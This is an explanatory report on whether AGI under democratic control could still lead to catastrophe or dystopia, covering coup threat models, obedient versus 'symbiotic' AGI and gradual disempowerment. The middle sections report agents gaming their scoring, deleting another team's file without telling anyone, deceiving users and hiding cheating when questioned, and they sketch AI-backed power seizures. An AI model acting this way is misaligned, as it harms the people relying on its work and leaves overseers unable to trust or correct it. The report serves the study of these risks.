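# Whether AGI under democratic governance could still cause catastrophic or dystopian outcomes

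## What it would mean to govern AGI democratically

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a collection of them, that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. Many warnings about AGI assume that it has a bad owner, such as a dictator or an unaccountable company. This report asks a harder question: whether AGI could still cause mass death or a permanent loss of freedom if well-meaning people governed it through institutions that citizens can elect, scrutinise, challenge in court and replace. People disagree about the answer partly because "democratic AI" has at least four meanings and "could" can mean anything from a remote chance to a near certainty.

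### AGI and superintelligence

The term AGI dates from 1997, when Mark Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and can be used wherever a task would otherwise need human intelligence. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, traces that history and proposes a test. The test divides intelligence into ten faculties, including perception, memory, reasoning and social cognition, and would score an AI system on each against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. A system above the median on all ten would match at least half of those people, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten would match almost all of them. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Political arguments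 need a definition based on work, because they depend on whether AI can replace the officials, soldiers and taxpayers governments now rely on.

People disagree about whether AGI already exists. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to judge for themselves (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser, in *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026), that AGI arrived once machines had language. He separates generality from level of intelligence, so he counts the first large language models as general even though they were barely articulate, whereas a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow. Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, would not apply the term to any system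 that has to read the entire internet to learn.

Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The AGI pioneers expected AGI to lead to superintelligence; Ben Goertzel told Musser that "the human level is an arbitrary point". People now often say AGI when they mean superintelligence, though the difference is large for a government. Officials who doubt an AGI's work can pay skilled people to check it, but a superintelligence might produce plans that no human can check.

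### Catastrophe and dystopia

A catastrophe, in this debate, is harm on the scale of mass death, or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. A dystopia is a lasting state of society in which people survive but lack freedom, a decent life or any real say, and cannot easily get out. Lacking any one of these is enough, so a dystopia can be comfortable. In such a country, machines might do the work while incomes rise every year, the hospitals are superb and the streets are safe. Elections take place on schedule, but the results change nothing important, and citizens cannot change that. The country is a dystopia even if most residents say they are content. A government that voters can remove after four years does not make a country a dystopia, however cruel or incompetent it is.

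Some philosophers of existential risk use "dystopia" even more broadly, for any future in which civilisation survives but permanently loses most of the value it could have achieved. By this definition, a world where people live pleasant lives can be a dystopia because a far better one was once possible. Two people who expect the same future can therefore give different estimates of the risk of dystopia if they define the word differently.

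### Four things called democratic AI

*How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (Summerfield, Argyle et al., 2024) defines democracy as a system in which political power belongs to the people and not to a monarch or a small elite. Citizens today use that power mainly by voting for representatives. Applied to AI, this idea covers four arrangements.

An elected government might own and run the system, much as it runs an army. Voters, legislators and judges would then have a direct line of authority over the operator, the body whose instructions the AI follows. The drawback is that the state, which constitutions exist to restrain, would hold the most powerful tool in the country.

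Private developers might instead run AGI under laws made by elected bodies. This is closest to present practice, in which companies build and operate the most capable models. The state and the company can check each other if regulators understand what they regulate and the company cannot outspend or outlast them.

Democratic governance might also mean that citizens vote or deliberate on what the system does. In *Democratic AI is Possible*, Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) point to Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as first steps. In both, the company asked members of the public how AI should behave. A company that does this voluntarily still picks the questions and may ignore the answers, so the public has democratic input but not democratic control, a distinction Seth Lazar and Alex Pascal emphasize.

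In the remaining sense, AI is democratic when everyone can use it. Companies often mean this when they promise to "democratise" AI. Seger's *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratisation"?* found that the phrase covers a variety of goals, some of which conflict. *4 ways to think about democratizing AI* lists them as wider use, wider participation in development, shared benefits and shared governance. Wider use conflicts with shared governance, for example, when a legislature votes to restrict a model that can help design a biological weapon. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising Seger's research, warns against equating democratisation with the spread of models.

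Only some of these arrangements amount to democratic governance in the sense of control by institutions that citizens can elect, scrutinise, challenge in court and replace. State operation and regulated private operation can both meet that standard. Deliberation meets it if the outcome binds the operator. Open access alone does not, because it doesn't settle who sets the rules. Nasi (2026) proposes in *When is AI democratic?* that AI is democratic when it helps to redistribute power and make power relations more equal, rather than centralising them. This test applies to all four arrangements, and a state could run AGI entirely within the law and still fail it.

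More voting does not always make a system more democratic. In *What does it mean for AI to be democratic?*, the essayist Andy Masley distinguishes pluralist democracy, which gives people with very different beliefs some control and some veto points, from homogenising democracy, which identifies the majority's values and imposes them on everyone. He gives the example of a town that is 80% Catholic and votes on the use of every building plot, so its Muslim residents never get a mosque. Similarly, if half the population hates an AI product, a quarter likes it and a quarter does not care, a simple vote would take it away from the people who like it. Masley also says that a chatbot with the median American's opinions would be unsure about evolution.

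Masley's objection is strongest while AI is one private product among many, as Masley partly concedes. Masley supports democratic control over AI's large-scale dangers, comparing it to the public having a say in whether their neighbours may have nuclear weapons, and accepts that everyone's opinions would become relevant if AI came to determine basically everything that happens. AGI is a step towards that situation. The objection still supports limits on majority rule. Without courts and minority rights to constrain a majority in charge of AGI, the people it outvotes may live in a dystopia even if most people are happy with the result.

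### What "benign" control assumes

Calling control of AGI benign assumes both that the people in charge want what is good for the public and that someone else can stop them if they do not, or if they are wrong. Either of these can easily be true without the other.

Google is an example of decent motives without accountability. In an interview that Masley quotes, Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind before Google bought it, describes spending much of a decade trying to put DeepMind's work under outside oversight. He considered Google "sort of well-intentioned". The company set up an ethics board with nine independent members, but they had no legal power to block a technology and depended on what the company chose to show them. Campaigners objected to one member, the president of a conservative think tank, over her past remarks about gay and transgender people. Members resigned,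 and the board collapsed within a week. Alphabet, Google's parent, then became too nervous to carry out a bolder plan to spin DeepMind out as a company with a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affected. Suleyman blames the campaign, but a company that sets up its own overseers can also dispense with them, as Google did after a week of bad publicity.

Voters and judges can act without an elected government's permission, and they keep that power when officials change. Relying on an official's good intentions works only while that person is in office. But elections and lawsuits mostly correct mistakes after they happen. That works much better for a bad tax law than for an engineered pandemic or a transfer of power that its beneficiaries can stop others from reversing. Even an honest, popular and fully accountable government may therefore make an error that nobody can correct.

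### Possible and likely

The main dispute is about how much democratic governance lowers the probability that AGI causes a catastrophe. The claim that AGI *could* still cause one is fairly uninformative, because any probability above zero makes it true, and no system of government reduces the risk of a powerful technology to zero.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that AGI without democratic control carries a 20% risk of catastrophe or dystopia, and that good governance cuts this to 5%. In that case governance works, because it removes three quarters of the risk, but democratic AGI could still end in disaster.

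The period a risk estimate covers matters as much as the percentage, and so does the alternative it is compared with. If the 5% applies to each decade separately, the total risk over five decades is about 23%, because the chance of avoiding harm in all five is 0.95^5, or about 77%. Without governance, at 20% a decade, the total would be about 67%. Someone who thinks AGI will arrive whatever a democracy decides will compare the 5% with the 20% and want to build AGI under good rules. But someone who thinks a democracy can refuse AGI will compare the 5% with the risk of going without it, and if that risk is 1%, well-governed AGI is five times as dangerous as having no AGI.

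A single total can also hide a bad trade-off. Suppose the original 20% is made up of 12 points from misuse, meaning deliberate use of AI to cause serious harm, and 8 from power concentration, in which a small group gains control that others can no longer check. Constant surveillance of every citizen might cut misuse from 12 points to 2 but raise power concentration from 8 to 13. The total would fall only to 15%, and a third of that would come from the government's own surveillance.

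### The assumption that AGI obeys

An AI system is intent-aligned, or obedient, if it tries to do what its operator wants, whether or not that is good. Such a system would help a general plan a coup as diligently as it would help a health ministry plan vaccinations.

Most arguments about democratic AGI assume intent alignment, meaning that the machines do as they are told, for two reasons. First, the assumption isolates the political problem, because making machines more obedient would not fix the harms that remain. Second, obedience makes several of the political dangers worse. Human soldiers and civil servants sometimes refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly, and a perfectly obedient replacement would do none of these things.

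Citizens may fully control a government that cannot control its AGI. In that case, voters can replace the minister, but the new minister inherits the same system. A court can order the operator to stop a practice, but the operator may be unable to make the system comply, or even to find out whether it has. Oversight would also weaken, because officials would rely on AI for the reports and tests they use to judge it. The UK's AI Security Institute raises this problem in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, noting that a model may seem to have a capability when it has only exploited the test. Democratic institutions would still decide who gives the orders, how widely to deploy the system and whether to switch it off while that is still possible, but good government would not be enough to make the outcome safe.

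Current systems obey most of the time, but how often they fail to varies widely by model. The security startup Gray Swan began publishing comparable figures in December 2026. Its test measures reward hacking, in which an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) games its scoring or crosses a line it should respect instead of doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was asked to free up space on a shared store, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without telling anyone. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 东方财富网 (East Money), adds the rates for several more of the models.

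| Model | Runs with cheating | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% | Gray Swan |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 4.1% | 东方财富网 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% | Gray Swan |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% | Gray Swan |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% | 东方财富网 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% | 东方财富网 |

The order near the top is uncertain. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, but Faisal gives its margin of error as 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between top and bottom is far too large to be chance, so a government's choice of supplier would matter a great deal. Even if the best rate, 0.8%, held in daily use, agents given a million tasks by a ministry would cheat in some way on 8,000 of them. Other tests have caught leading developers' models cheating more often. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), the AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted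 to cheat in 12.6% of runs on the institute's cybersecurity evaluations and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, and that models often failed to admit it when questioned afterwards.

These are mostly small offences on set tasks, a long way from a machine defying its government. More serious cases appear in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue kept by METR, which evaluates AI models. It lists 44 episodes in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions, 25 of them involving both overreach and deception, though it cannot show how common such incidents are. Cheating also spreads between agents. In 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, found that agents which rarely cheated alone did so 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34%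 still cheated. A government using AGI would probably run many agents side by side, and a low cheating rate for one agent tested alone is weak evidence of how faithfully thousands would carry out an instruction together.

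## The view that whoever commands obedient AGI can override democracy

In *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies* (2023), the philosopher Simon Friederich argues that AGI would create a catastrophic danger even if developers stopped it from cheating and it reliably did what its operators wanted. Its obedience would make the operators so powerful that, given enough time, somebody would almost certainly abuse that power, which could lead to human extinction or a permanent dystopia. His argument is about liberal democracies, and it applies even if the first people in charge are honest.

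### Why rules on access might not hold

Friederich takes AGI to be far more intelligent than any person and expects such intelligence to bring power, since a system that makes scientific breakthroughs by itself can also produce better weapons and surveillance. Because the AGI is obedient, that power goes to its operator. Someone with a monopoly or near-monopoly on such a system might be able to do far more with it than anyone can do today with nuclear weapons.

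He has something close to superintelligence in mind, but a large enough workforce of ordinary AGIs might have a similar effect. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar estimate in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that by 2030 AI companies could run millions or even billions of AI workers around the clock, if AI by then used computing power as efficiently as the human brain does.

A democracy would probably treat AGI as it treats weapons and state secrets. It might let only elected leaders use the most powerful functions, and set rules for how they may use them and when they must hand them on. Friederich argues that these rules bind only the leader, so an obedient AGI would still follow a president's orders when they broke the rules. Other people, such as judges, legislators and army officers, would have to enforce the rules, and they may be unable to stop a president whose power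 the AGI has multiplied. Friederich compares such an AGI to an army that puts its leader's wishes above the rules on its use.

Friederich's conclusion does not follow entirely from the definition of obedience. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, accept that obedient AGI creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, but they point out that the conclusion depends on whom the AGI obeys. A system that serves one president may ignore everyone else's interests, while a system that serves every being whose interests matter morally leaves nobody outside that group to harm. An AGI might also share its operator's goals at the start without updating them later, so if a president became a would-be dictator, it would still pursue the president's original goals.

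These possibilities are less reassuring given how developers make AI obey. In one common technique, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The technique works for anyone who can run the training, whatever they prefer, and a small amount of further training can undo what came before. Insiders could therefore retrain an AGI that served everyone so that it served them instead. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung conclude that many current techniques plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. Friederich's worry remains, but it is a claim about engineering and institutions that could turn out to be false.

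### The people who can refuse an order

Friederich's argument looks weakest where it claims that nobody could stop a leader who had an AGI. At present other people often can, because even dictators need soldiers to fight, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy going. Soldiers and other elites staged more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but coup attempts are rare in mature democracies. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar attribute this to soldiers who are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too. An officer planning a coup has to ask such people for help, and any of them may refuse or report the plot.

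With AGI, someone plotting a coup might not need the cooperation of soldiers and officials, because machines would have replaced the people who might have refused. Strikes would lose their force once machines could do the strikers' work. A new ruler could also replace the allies who had helped with the coup, and so avoid sharing power with anyone. The plotters would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest did not intervene.

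A well-meaning government could create these conditions without anyone planning a coup. Davidson and colleagues imagine a country that hurries to replace its soldiers with robots because tension with a rival is rising. The head of state, as commander-in-chief, presses for robots that obey presidential orders. This sounds democratic, because elected civilians are supposed to command the armed forces. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots would sometimes carry out an illegal order.

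The danger extends beyond presidents. A developer could make its systems loyal to one person and have them hide it until governments and armies depended on them. Davidson and colleagues think the leaders of AI companies are the likeliest people to do this. A small group could also keep the most capable systems to itself and use them to plan better than everyone else. Voters cannot remove the chief executive of an AI company as they can a president.

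All of these routes need AI far more capable than any that existed when Davidson and colleagues published in April 2025, and the military ones mostly need robots that can fully replace soldiers. As long as an army depends on people, the old protection against coups at least partly remains.

### What a seizure of power could lead to

Friederich describes three kinds of disaster. In the military scenarios, an operator uses AGI as a weapon that is more versatile than a nuclear arsenal and easier to aim. The operator might not need new weapons, because AGI could help manipulate, bypass or replace the people who control existing nuclear weapons.

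In the totalitarian scenarios, the operator becomes a dictator whom nobody can remove. The dictator uses surveillance and automated policing against opponents at home and military superiority against enemies abroad, perhaps eventually establishing a world government. Dictatorships often become unstable when several people hope to succeed the ruler, and Friederich speculates that AGI might postpone that problem by finding ways to extend the dictator's life.

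An AGI that is obedient at first might also stop obeying and end up in control itself. A dictator could give it wide autonomy because it handles threats more efficiently than any person, and then, willingly or not, irreversibly hand over most of the remaining power.

Friederich calls each scenario extremely speculative, but bases his case on the claim that *some* serious misuse will happen eventually. Unlikely scenarios can add up, since three independent scenarios with a 10% chance each give a 27% chance that at least one happens. But Friederich's scenarios are not independent, because most of them begin with an operator whom nobody can check. If a democracy prevents that, it prevents most of the scenarios at once.

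A seizure of power would not necessarily lead to a permanent dystopia. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), concentrated power is not enough to establish catastrophe, and anyone who predicts one has to explain how the power becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail. Many dictatorships have fallen, but in an interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi recorded in December 2025, Hadshar suggested why an AI-backed one might not. Rival states conquered Nazi Germany, and the Soviet Union lost a long competition with countries that had different systems. A regime that dominated the whole world would have no rivals to conquer or outcompete it. If several powers survived, they might use AI to enforce a permanent deal dividing the world's resources between them, though Hadshar is not sure this will be technically possible.

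This explanation fits some countries better than others. A coup in a small state would leave powerful rivals abroad, but a coup in the country with the most advanced AI might not, and that country could well be a democracy.

### Building superintelligence first

Some strategists hope that a coalition of democracies will win the race to superintelligence and then use its lead to press other countries into accepting limits. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes this hope and a warning from Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman about "snap coups", in which whoever controls a superintelligence uses it to subvert any political or military authority. The democratic governments that had won the race would be as vulnerable as any others.

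In his April 2026 essay *By Strong Default, ASI Will End Liberal Democracy*, Michael Dickens imagines that DARPA, the US military's research agency, builds the first artificial superintelligence (ASI) and that the head of the programme decides to seize power. If the president sends troops to capture the data centres, the ASI defeats them. If Congress orders DARPA to give up the system, DARPA refuses. Democracy then continues only as long as the programme head allows it. Dickens expects the same result whether a democracy or a dictatorship builds ASI first.

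Dickens says "by strong default" because he sees two ways democracy might survive. One is for AI to improve slowly, with many different people controlling it at every stage and no new generation strong enough to overpower all the copies of the previous one. He thinks this would be hard to arrange. The best systems need enormous computing facilities, developers have strong incentives not to share them, and the leading companies are trying to make AI that improves itself quickly.

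Democracy might also survive if the superintelligence refused orders that violated people's civil liberties. The people who trained it would still have great influence, so lawmakers would have to regulate them before they became too powerful. The law might, for example, require them to open their training process to auditors and to steer the system towards valuing liberal democracy. Dickens admits it is not at all obvious how such laws would work or how anyone would enforce them.

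Readers of the essay have objected that it assumes uncontested control. Dozens of serious developers in rival countries are competing, so nobody may get far enough ahead. Officials would probably notice that DARPA was close to a superintelligence and would step in. Staff who discovered a plot could leak or sabotage it. The United States could not govern Vietnam, Afghanistan or Iraq despite overwhelming military strength, and one reader pointed out that Oppenheimer did not take over the country after building the atomic bomb.

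The historical examples are less reassuring than they look, because in each case power depended on other people, and AGI might remove that limit. Oppenheimer could not have used a bomb without an air force to drop it, and a bomb cannot do administrative work such as collecting taxes. Governing Afghanistan took soldiers, police and officials who were willing to cooperate.

The objections about rivals and staff are stronger, at least early on. In a project with hundreds of researchers, any of them could become a whistleblower, and a developer with a lead of a few months has competitors whose systems are nearly as good. Both protections weaken if AI takes over AI research, because a project could then extend its lead with far fewer people. Dickens's scenario is therefore much more plausible after a sudden jump in capability than after gradual progress, and he accepts that nobody knows which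 to expect.

### A danger that lasts as long as the machine

Friederich's "almost certainly" depends on how long the risk lasts. He uses the philosopher Nick Bostrom's distinction between transition risks and state risks. A transition risk comes from making a change and ends when the change is complete, like the risk of crossing a minefield. A state risk comes from remaining in a situation, like the risk of living beside a volcano. Friederich thinks disobedient AGI is mainly a transition risk, because the danger may be very high at first but falls to nearly nothing once developers learn how to make AGI obey. He thinks obedient AGI is mainly a state risk, because the opportunity to abuse it never goes away.

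The long-run risk that someone will use obedient AGI to override democracy depends heavily on whether the yearly risk falls over time. Suppose, for illustration, that a democracy with obedient AGI faces a 0.5% chance each year that someone will use it to seize permanent control. The chance of a seizure is then 22% over 50 years (1 − 0.995^50) and 39% over 100 years. If the yearly chance instead starts at 0.5% but halves every decade, most of the danger comes in the first 20 years, and the total never reaches 10%.

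| Yearly chance of a seizure | Over 50 years | Over 100 years | Over unlimited time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5%, constant | 22% | 39% | approaches 100% |
| 0.5% at first, halving every decade | 9.2% | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 0.05%, constant | 2.5% | 4.9% | approaches 100% |

In this example, a low but constant risk is safer than a falling one for about two centuries, and more dangerous after that. Friederich gives no figures of his own, but his conclusion holds only if the yearly risk does not fall towards zero.

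He thinks luck will run out because power may corrupt the people who operate AGI and because new people will replace them. Elections make the second problem worse. A country with four-year terms chooses a leader 12 or 13 times in 50 years, and one bad choice might be enough if that leader can use AGI to stay in power.

Having several operators might help, because a dictator in one country would face other countries with AGI. Friederich doubts that this balance would be stable. Nuclear deterrence works partly because everyone can tell whether a country has used a nuclear weapon, whereas a hostile use of AGI could be covert and deniable. Having more operators also creates more opportunities for a seizure of power. If ten countries each had an independent 0.5% chance of a seizure every year, the chance of at least one within 50 years would be 92%, though the other countries might contain it.

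Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar are more hopeful. They call the present risk alarmingly high but think countermeasures could reduce it to very low levels if work starts early. Most of their proposals are meant to recreate the need for other people's agreement in a world of machines. Orders to military AI would pass through several officers or need several approvals, so that no one person could command enough force for a coup. Armed forces would buy from several independent developers, so that secret loyalties in one company's AI would not be enough for a coup to succeed. Outside auditors would look for hidden loyalties in a model's inner workings and training data, and security rules would bind chief executives as well as junior staff. Legislators from all the major parties would know what the best systems can do. They also want AI that follows the law and refuses to help with a coup, and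 they advise against merging all advanced development into one national project unless other dangers make it necessary.

A determined leader could dismantle some of these safeguards. Davidson and colleagues reply that a government cannot rewrite its contract with a supplier by itself, and that other powerful people would resist the removal of a safeguard because they would lose out. They also expect many would-be rulers to be opportunists who would try to seize power only if they had an easy chance. Safeguards seem likely to deter opportunists, but they offer less protection against someone who spends years removing them one at a time.

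Other safeguards may only shift the risk of a power grab from companies to governments. Hadshar gave Qureshi the example of auditing AI systems for secret loyalties. Such audits would make it harder for a company to take over the state, but they would also stop a well-intentioned company from secretly keeping a way to disable its systems if a government tried to seize power with them. Government oversight of AI companies similarly protects the public from the companies but gives officials more control over the technology.

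AI systems also need a way to handle cases where the law is unclear. If they all deferred to a supreme court on what the law means, the court could stage a coup. Today, if judges baselessly claimed the power to make laws and run the government, the army would probably ignore them. An AI system that refuses illegal orders would still need some way to recognise an absurd ruling. Davidson and colleagues have no firm solution beyond testing models in advance on an enormous number of strange cases.

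History gives some support to the optimists. In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue that forecasts of permanent catastrophe underestimate the institutional dynamics that helped liberal societies avoid crises predicted in the past. But those societies' governments needed their soldiers, officials and workers, so this history is limited evidence about a government that needs none of them. The yearly risk can fall only if new safeguards are working before machines replace the people who provide the old ones.

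### An AGI that serves no particular operator

Friederich does not expect access rules to be enough, and he sees serious drawbacks in a ban. He proposes that a democracy stop aiming for obedience and instead build AGI that helps meet people's needs, respects human and civil rights, and resists anyone who tries to take it over. It would also make sure that newer AGI systems did the same. He calls this arrangement symbiotic because people and machines would benefit each other without either serving the other, and he describes the AGI as an "intergenerational social project".

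He models symbiotic AGI on existing institutions. Universities follow norms such as organised scepticism and disinterestedness, which help protect them from powerful people who want research to suit their interests. Energy systems provide an essential service whether they are publicly or privately owned, so symbiotic AGI would not have to belong to the state. Its effect on power would resemble that of a constitutional court, or of a constitution together with some of the institutions that protect it. If a president ordered it to rig an election, it would not comply.

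Such a system would need goals of its own, and some of them might be odd. Friederich imagines an AGI that prefers people to live in big cities, or favours certain market rules or kinds of art. People would freely go along with these preferences to some extent as their side of the bargain. Letting dictatorships join the project without changing would remove much of the AGI's value as a protector of rights, but if they were excluded unless they changed, they would develop their own. Friederich hopes that rapid economic growth in the democracies would persuade other countries to accept human rights in order to take part.

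Friederich sees two problems with building obedient AGI first and setting it free later. Copies of the first systems may spread quickly, which would make it hard to change what AGI is like, and the operators would have to give up enormous power voluntarily. He suggests that a project that never demanded obedience might even be more honest, since its AGI would have less reason to hide its goals. This is doubtful, because a system with dangerous goals would still benefit from making them look harmless. People may also know that an AGI has goals of its own without knowing how dangerous those goals are.

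The biggest drawback of an AGI that resists capture is that nobody could correct it if its values were wrong. It has to refuse some instructions from the people in power, but a legitimate government that has found a mistake in the system will also want to give it new instructions. Suppose the AGI's idea of privacy prevents doctors from tracing an epidemic, and a large majority in parliament votes to change it. The AGI might not be able to tell this vote from an attempt to weaken people's rights. The mistake stays unless the AGI gives way to every lawful majority, in which case a would-be dictator with a majority can capture it.

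Dickens sees the same difficulty in a superintelligence that protects democracy, and adds that it might prevent people from ever replacing liberal democracy with something better. One reader of his essay proposed using an obedient AI researcher, kept inside the laboratory, to design the incorruptible system. Another replied that this doesn't remove the difficulty, because people would then have to trust the researcher. They would also have to trust whoever gave it orders.

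Symbiotic AGI would also fail the usual test of democratic governance, since citizens could not replace it. People might live freely under it and change their governments as they pleased if it had good values, but bad values would create a dystopia even without a dictator.

Friederich's proposal therefore replaces a state risk with a transition risk. Most of the danger would come when people settled the AGI's values, and much less afterwards. To continue with invented figures, suppose there were a 15% chance of getting those values disastrously wrong. If obedient AGI carried a constant 0.5% yearly risk, its cumulative risk would pass 15% after about 32 years, and symbiosis would be the better choice for anyone looking further ahead than that. If safeguards halved the yearly risk every decade, the cumulative risk would stay below 10%, and a democracy would do better to keep obedient AGI, which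 it can correct.

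## The view that citizens lose influence even while elections continue

A democracy might stop any would-be dictator from seizing its AGI and still end up with citizens who decide very little. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could happen without a coup, a rebellion by machines or a sudden jump in AI capability. Companies, officials and voters would each hand work and decisions to AI for sensible reasons, until people's wishes had little effect on the economy, the culture or the state. The argument later appeared at ICML, a leading machine learning conference, under the title *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

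### Having a vote and being needed

The argument has six steps. The first is that markets, governments and other large institutions give people much of what they want, although nothing guarantees that they will.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that institutions serve people's interests for two reasons. People control them explicitly by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. People also control them implicitly, because institutions cannot run without human work and thinking. For example, people can reliably buy coffee without voting for it because farmers, lorry drivers and baristas earn money by supplying it, and customers have money to spend because others need their work too. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit control matters more for governments. It is also easy to overlook, since no society has ever been without it.

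Third, replacing people with AI would weaken both kinds of control. A household without wages, for example, has less to spend and so less influence over what companies produce. Fourth, where institutions already reward harmful results, AI would pursue those results more effectively. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, gave the example of clickbait in an interview with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025. Viewers regret watching it and producers know it is bad, but producers who make something better lose their audience, and this would still be true if everyone involved had a perfectly obedient AI.

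The fifth step is that institutions influence one another, so a failure in one can spread. Finally, if enough institutions drift away from what people want, people can no longer command resources or affect outcomes, and perhaps can't even feed themselves.

The first two steps describe the present, and a good deal of historical evidence supports them. The third is plausible if AGI is cheaper and better than people at nearly everything. Most of the dispute is about the last two, which are predictions about how institutions would behave in conditions nobody has seen.

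### Taxes, soldiers and laws

Governments need their citizens' money, labour and willingness to fight. Kulveit and colleagues, drawing on the historian Charles Tilly, argue that this need did much to make states responsive to them. A government that wanted a skilled workforce had a reason to build schools, and one that wanted a motivated army had a reason to extend political rights. They think the same pressure helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies about two generations after their authoritarian rulers began investing in education.

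If AI produced most of a country's output, most tax revenue would come from AI profits. The government would then gain little by educating its citizens and could ignore them with little consequence, much as some oil states can now.

Soldiers and police who can refuse orders restrain even a government that is not planning a coup. If it treats the population too harshly, the soldiers and police who come from that population might overthrow it or stand aside while someone else does. Automating their work would weaken that restraint. A lawful government with good surveillance might also predict protests and stop them before they put any pressure on it.

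Law also depends on people, since legislators write it and judges and officials use discretion in applying it. If AI drafted the bills and helped decide the cases, the law could become too complicated for anyone to follow unaided. A citizen who wanted to challenge a decision would need an AI to explain it, and the judge would need another to review it.

Elections could continue even as voters lose influence over policy. Suppose a housing minister asks an AI system which policy would work, then has it draft the bill and check that the bill is legal. The bill runs to 40,000 pages, so the parliamentary committee uses AI to examine it. Rents rise anyway, and voters remove the minister. The new minister asks the same system the same questions and gets similar answers. The voters, the committee and both ministers have kept all their formal powers, but the outcome depends mainly on which options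 the system presents as sensible.

Duvenaud expects voters to notice and object. He thinks politicians will promise to protect jobs and keep people in charge but will have no workable way to slow automation, so voters will keep electing candidates who cannot deliver. Rose Hadshar discussed a related problem with Qureshi: checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed, and they may not work on governments that use vast numbers of fast AI workers.

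Automation can make citizens better or worse at judging their government, depending on which work it replaces. *The Division of Understanding* (2026), a theoretical study of democratic accountability, assumes that people use knowledge from their jobs when they vote. In its model, when AI takes over specialised tasks, more people work as coordinators, who need to understand how different fields fit together, and voters become better informed. The effect reverses when AI takes over coordination. The first result is encouraging for the years before AGI, but AGI could do both kinds of work.

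### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two degrees of disempowerment. When it is relative, people keep what they have, or even gain, while their share of influence shrinks. When it is absolute, they struggle to meet basic needs or protect basic freedoms.

| | Relative | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | People get richer, but AI makes most decisions about spending and investment | Machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials |
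| Culture | Human art flourishes in a small niche | Ideas that harm people spread from one AI system to another |
| State | Services improve and elections continue, but voters rarely affect decisions | The state treats people as a risk to manage, under laws they cannot understand |

Relative disempowerment could be hard to recognise because the usual statistics would look excellent. One comparison is with many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose artists have better tools and wider audiences than ever, while their cultures remain marginal in the countries around them.

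Relative disempowerment amounts to a dystopia only if people cannot easily regain their influence, however much they have lost. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, disempowerment is permanent only if people have also lost every realistic means of regaining influence. A country that has handed its tax system to AI but employs people who could run it still has such a means.

Duvenaud thinks the comfortable stage could last a long time. The danger would increase once the machine economy grew enough to make land or energy scarce. A family living on an acre of land might then look wasteful, because the same resources could run millions of digital minds that many people considered more deserving. He notes that property taxes already push some older people out of houses larger than they need. He admits that this is one of the vaguer parts of the story, and that people might keep a small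 share of the wealth forever.

### How a loss in one place spreads

Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections people usually expect to keep institutions in check, such as governments regulating companies and public opinion restraining governments, can also do harm. For example, the tobacco industry spent decades using its profits to influence both legislation and public attitudes.

Addressing the problem in one area can also worsen it in another. If the state pays everyone an income from AI profits, it solves the economic problem but leaves citizens dependent on a government that no longer depends on their taxes. If the state protects people from manipulative AI-made culture, officials gain more power over what people read and believe. Giving voters more direct power over the state would help limit the power of officials, but it would also make it easier for anyone who could manipulate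 voters to control policy.

These examples show that harm can spread between institutions, but not that it will spread faster than help. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, asked in his 2025 critique why institutions that begin in fairly good condition would not keep one another that way. The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, similarly objects that in the paper's scenario every feedback loop makes matters worse and society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. Real societies respond to what they expect as well as to what has already happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can cause a run that destroys it, and a widespread belief that AI is about to make people powerless could start a mass movement years before that happened.

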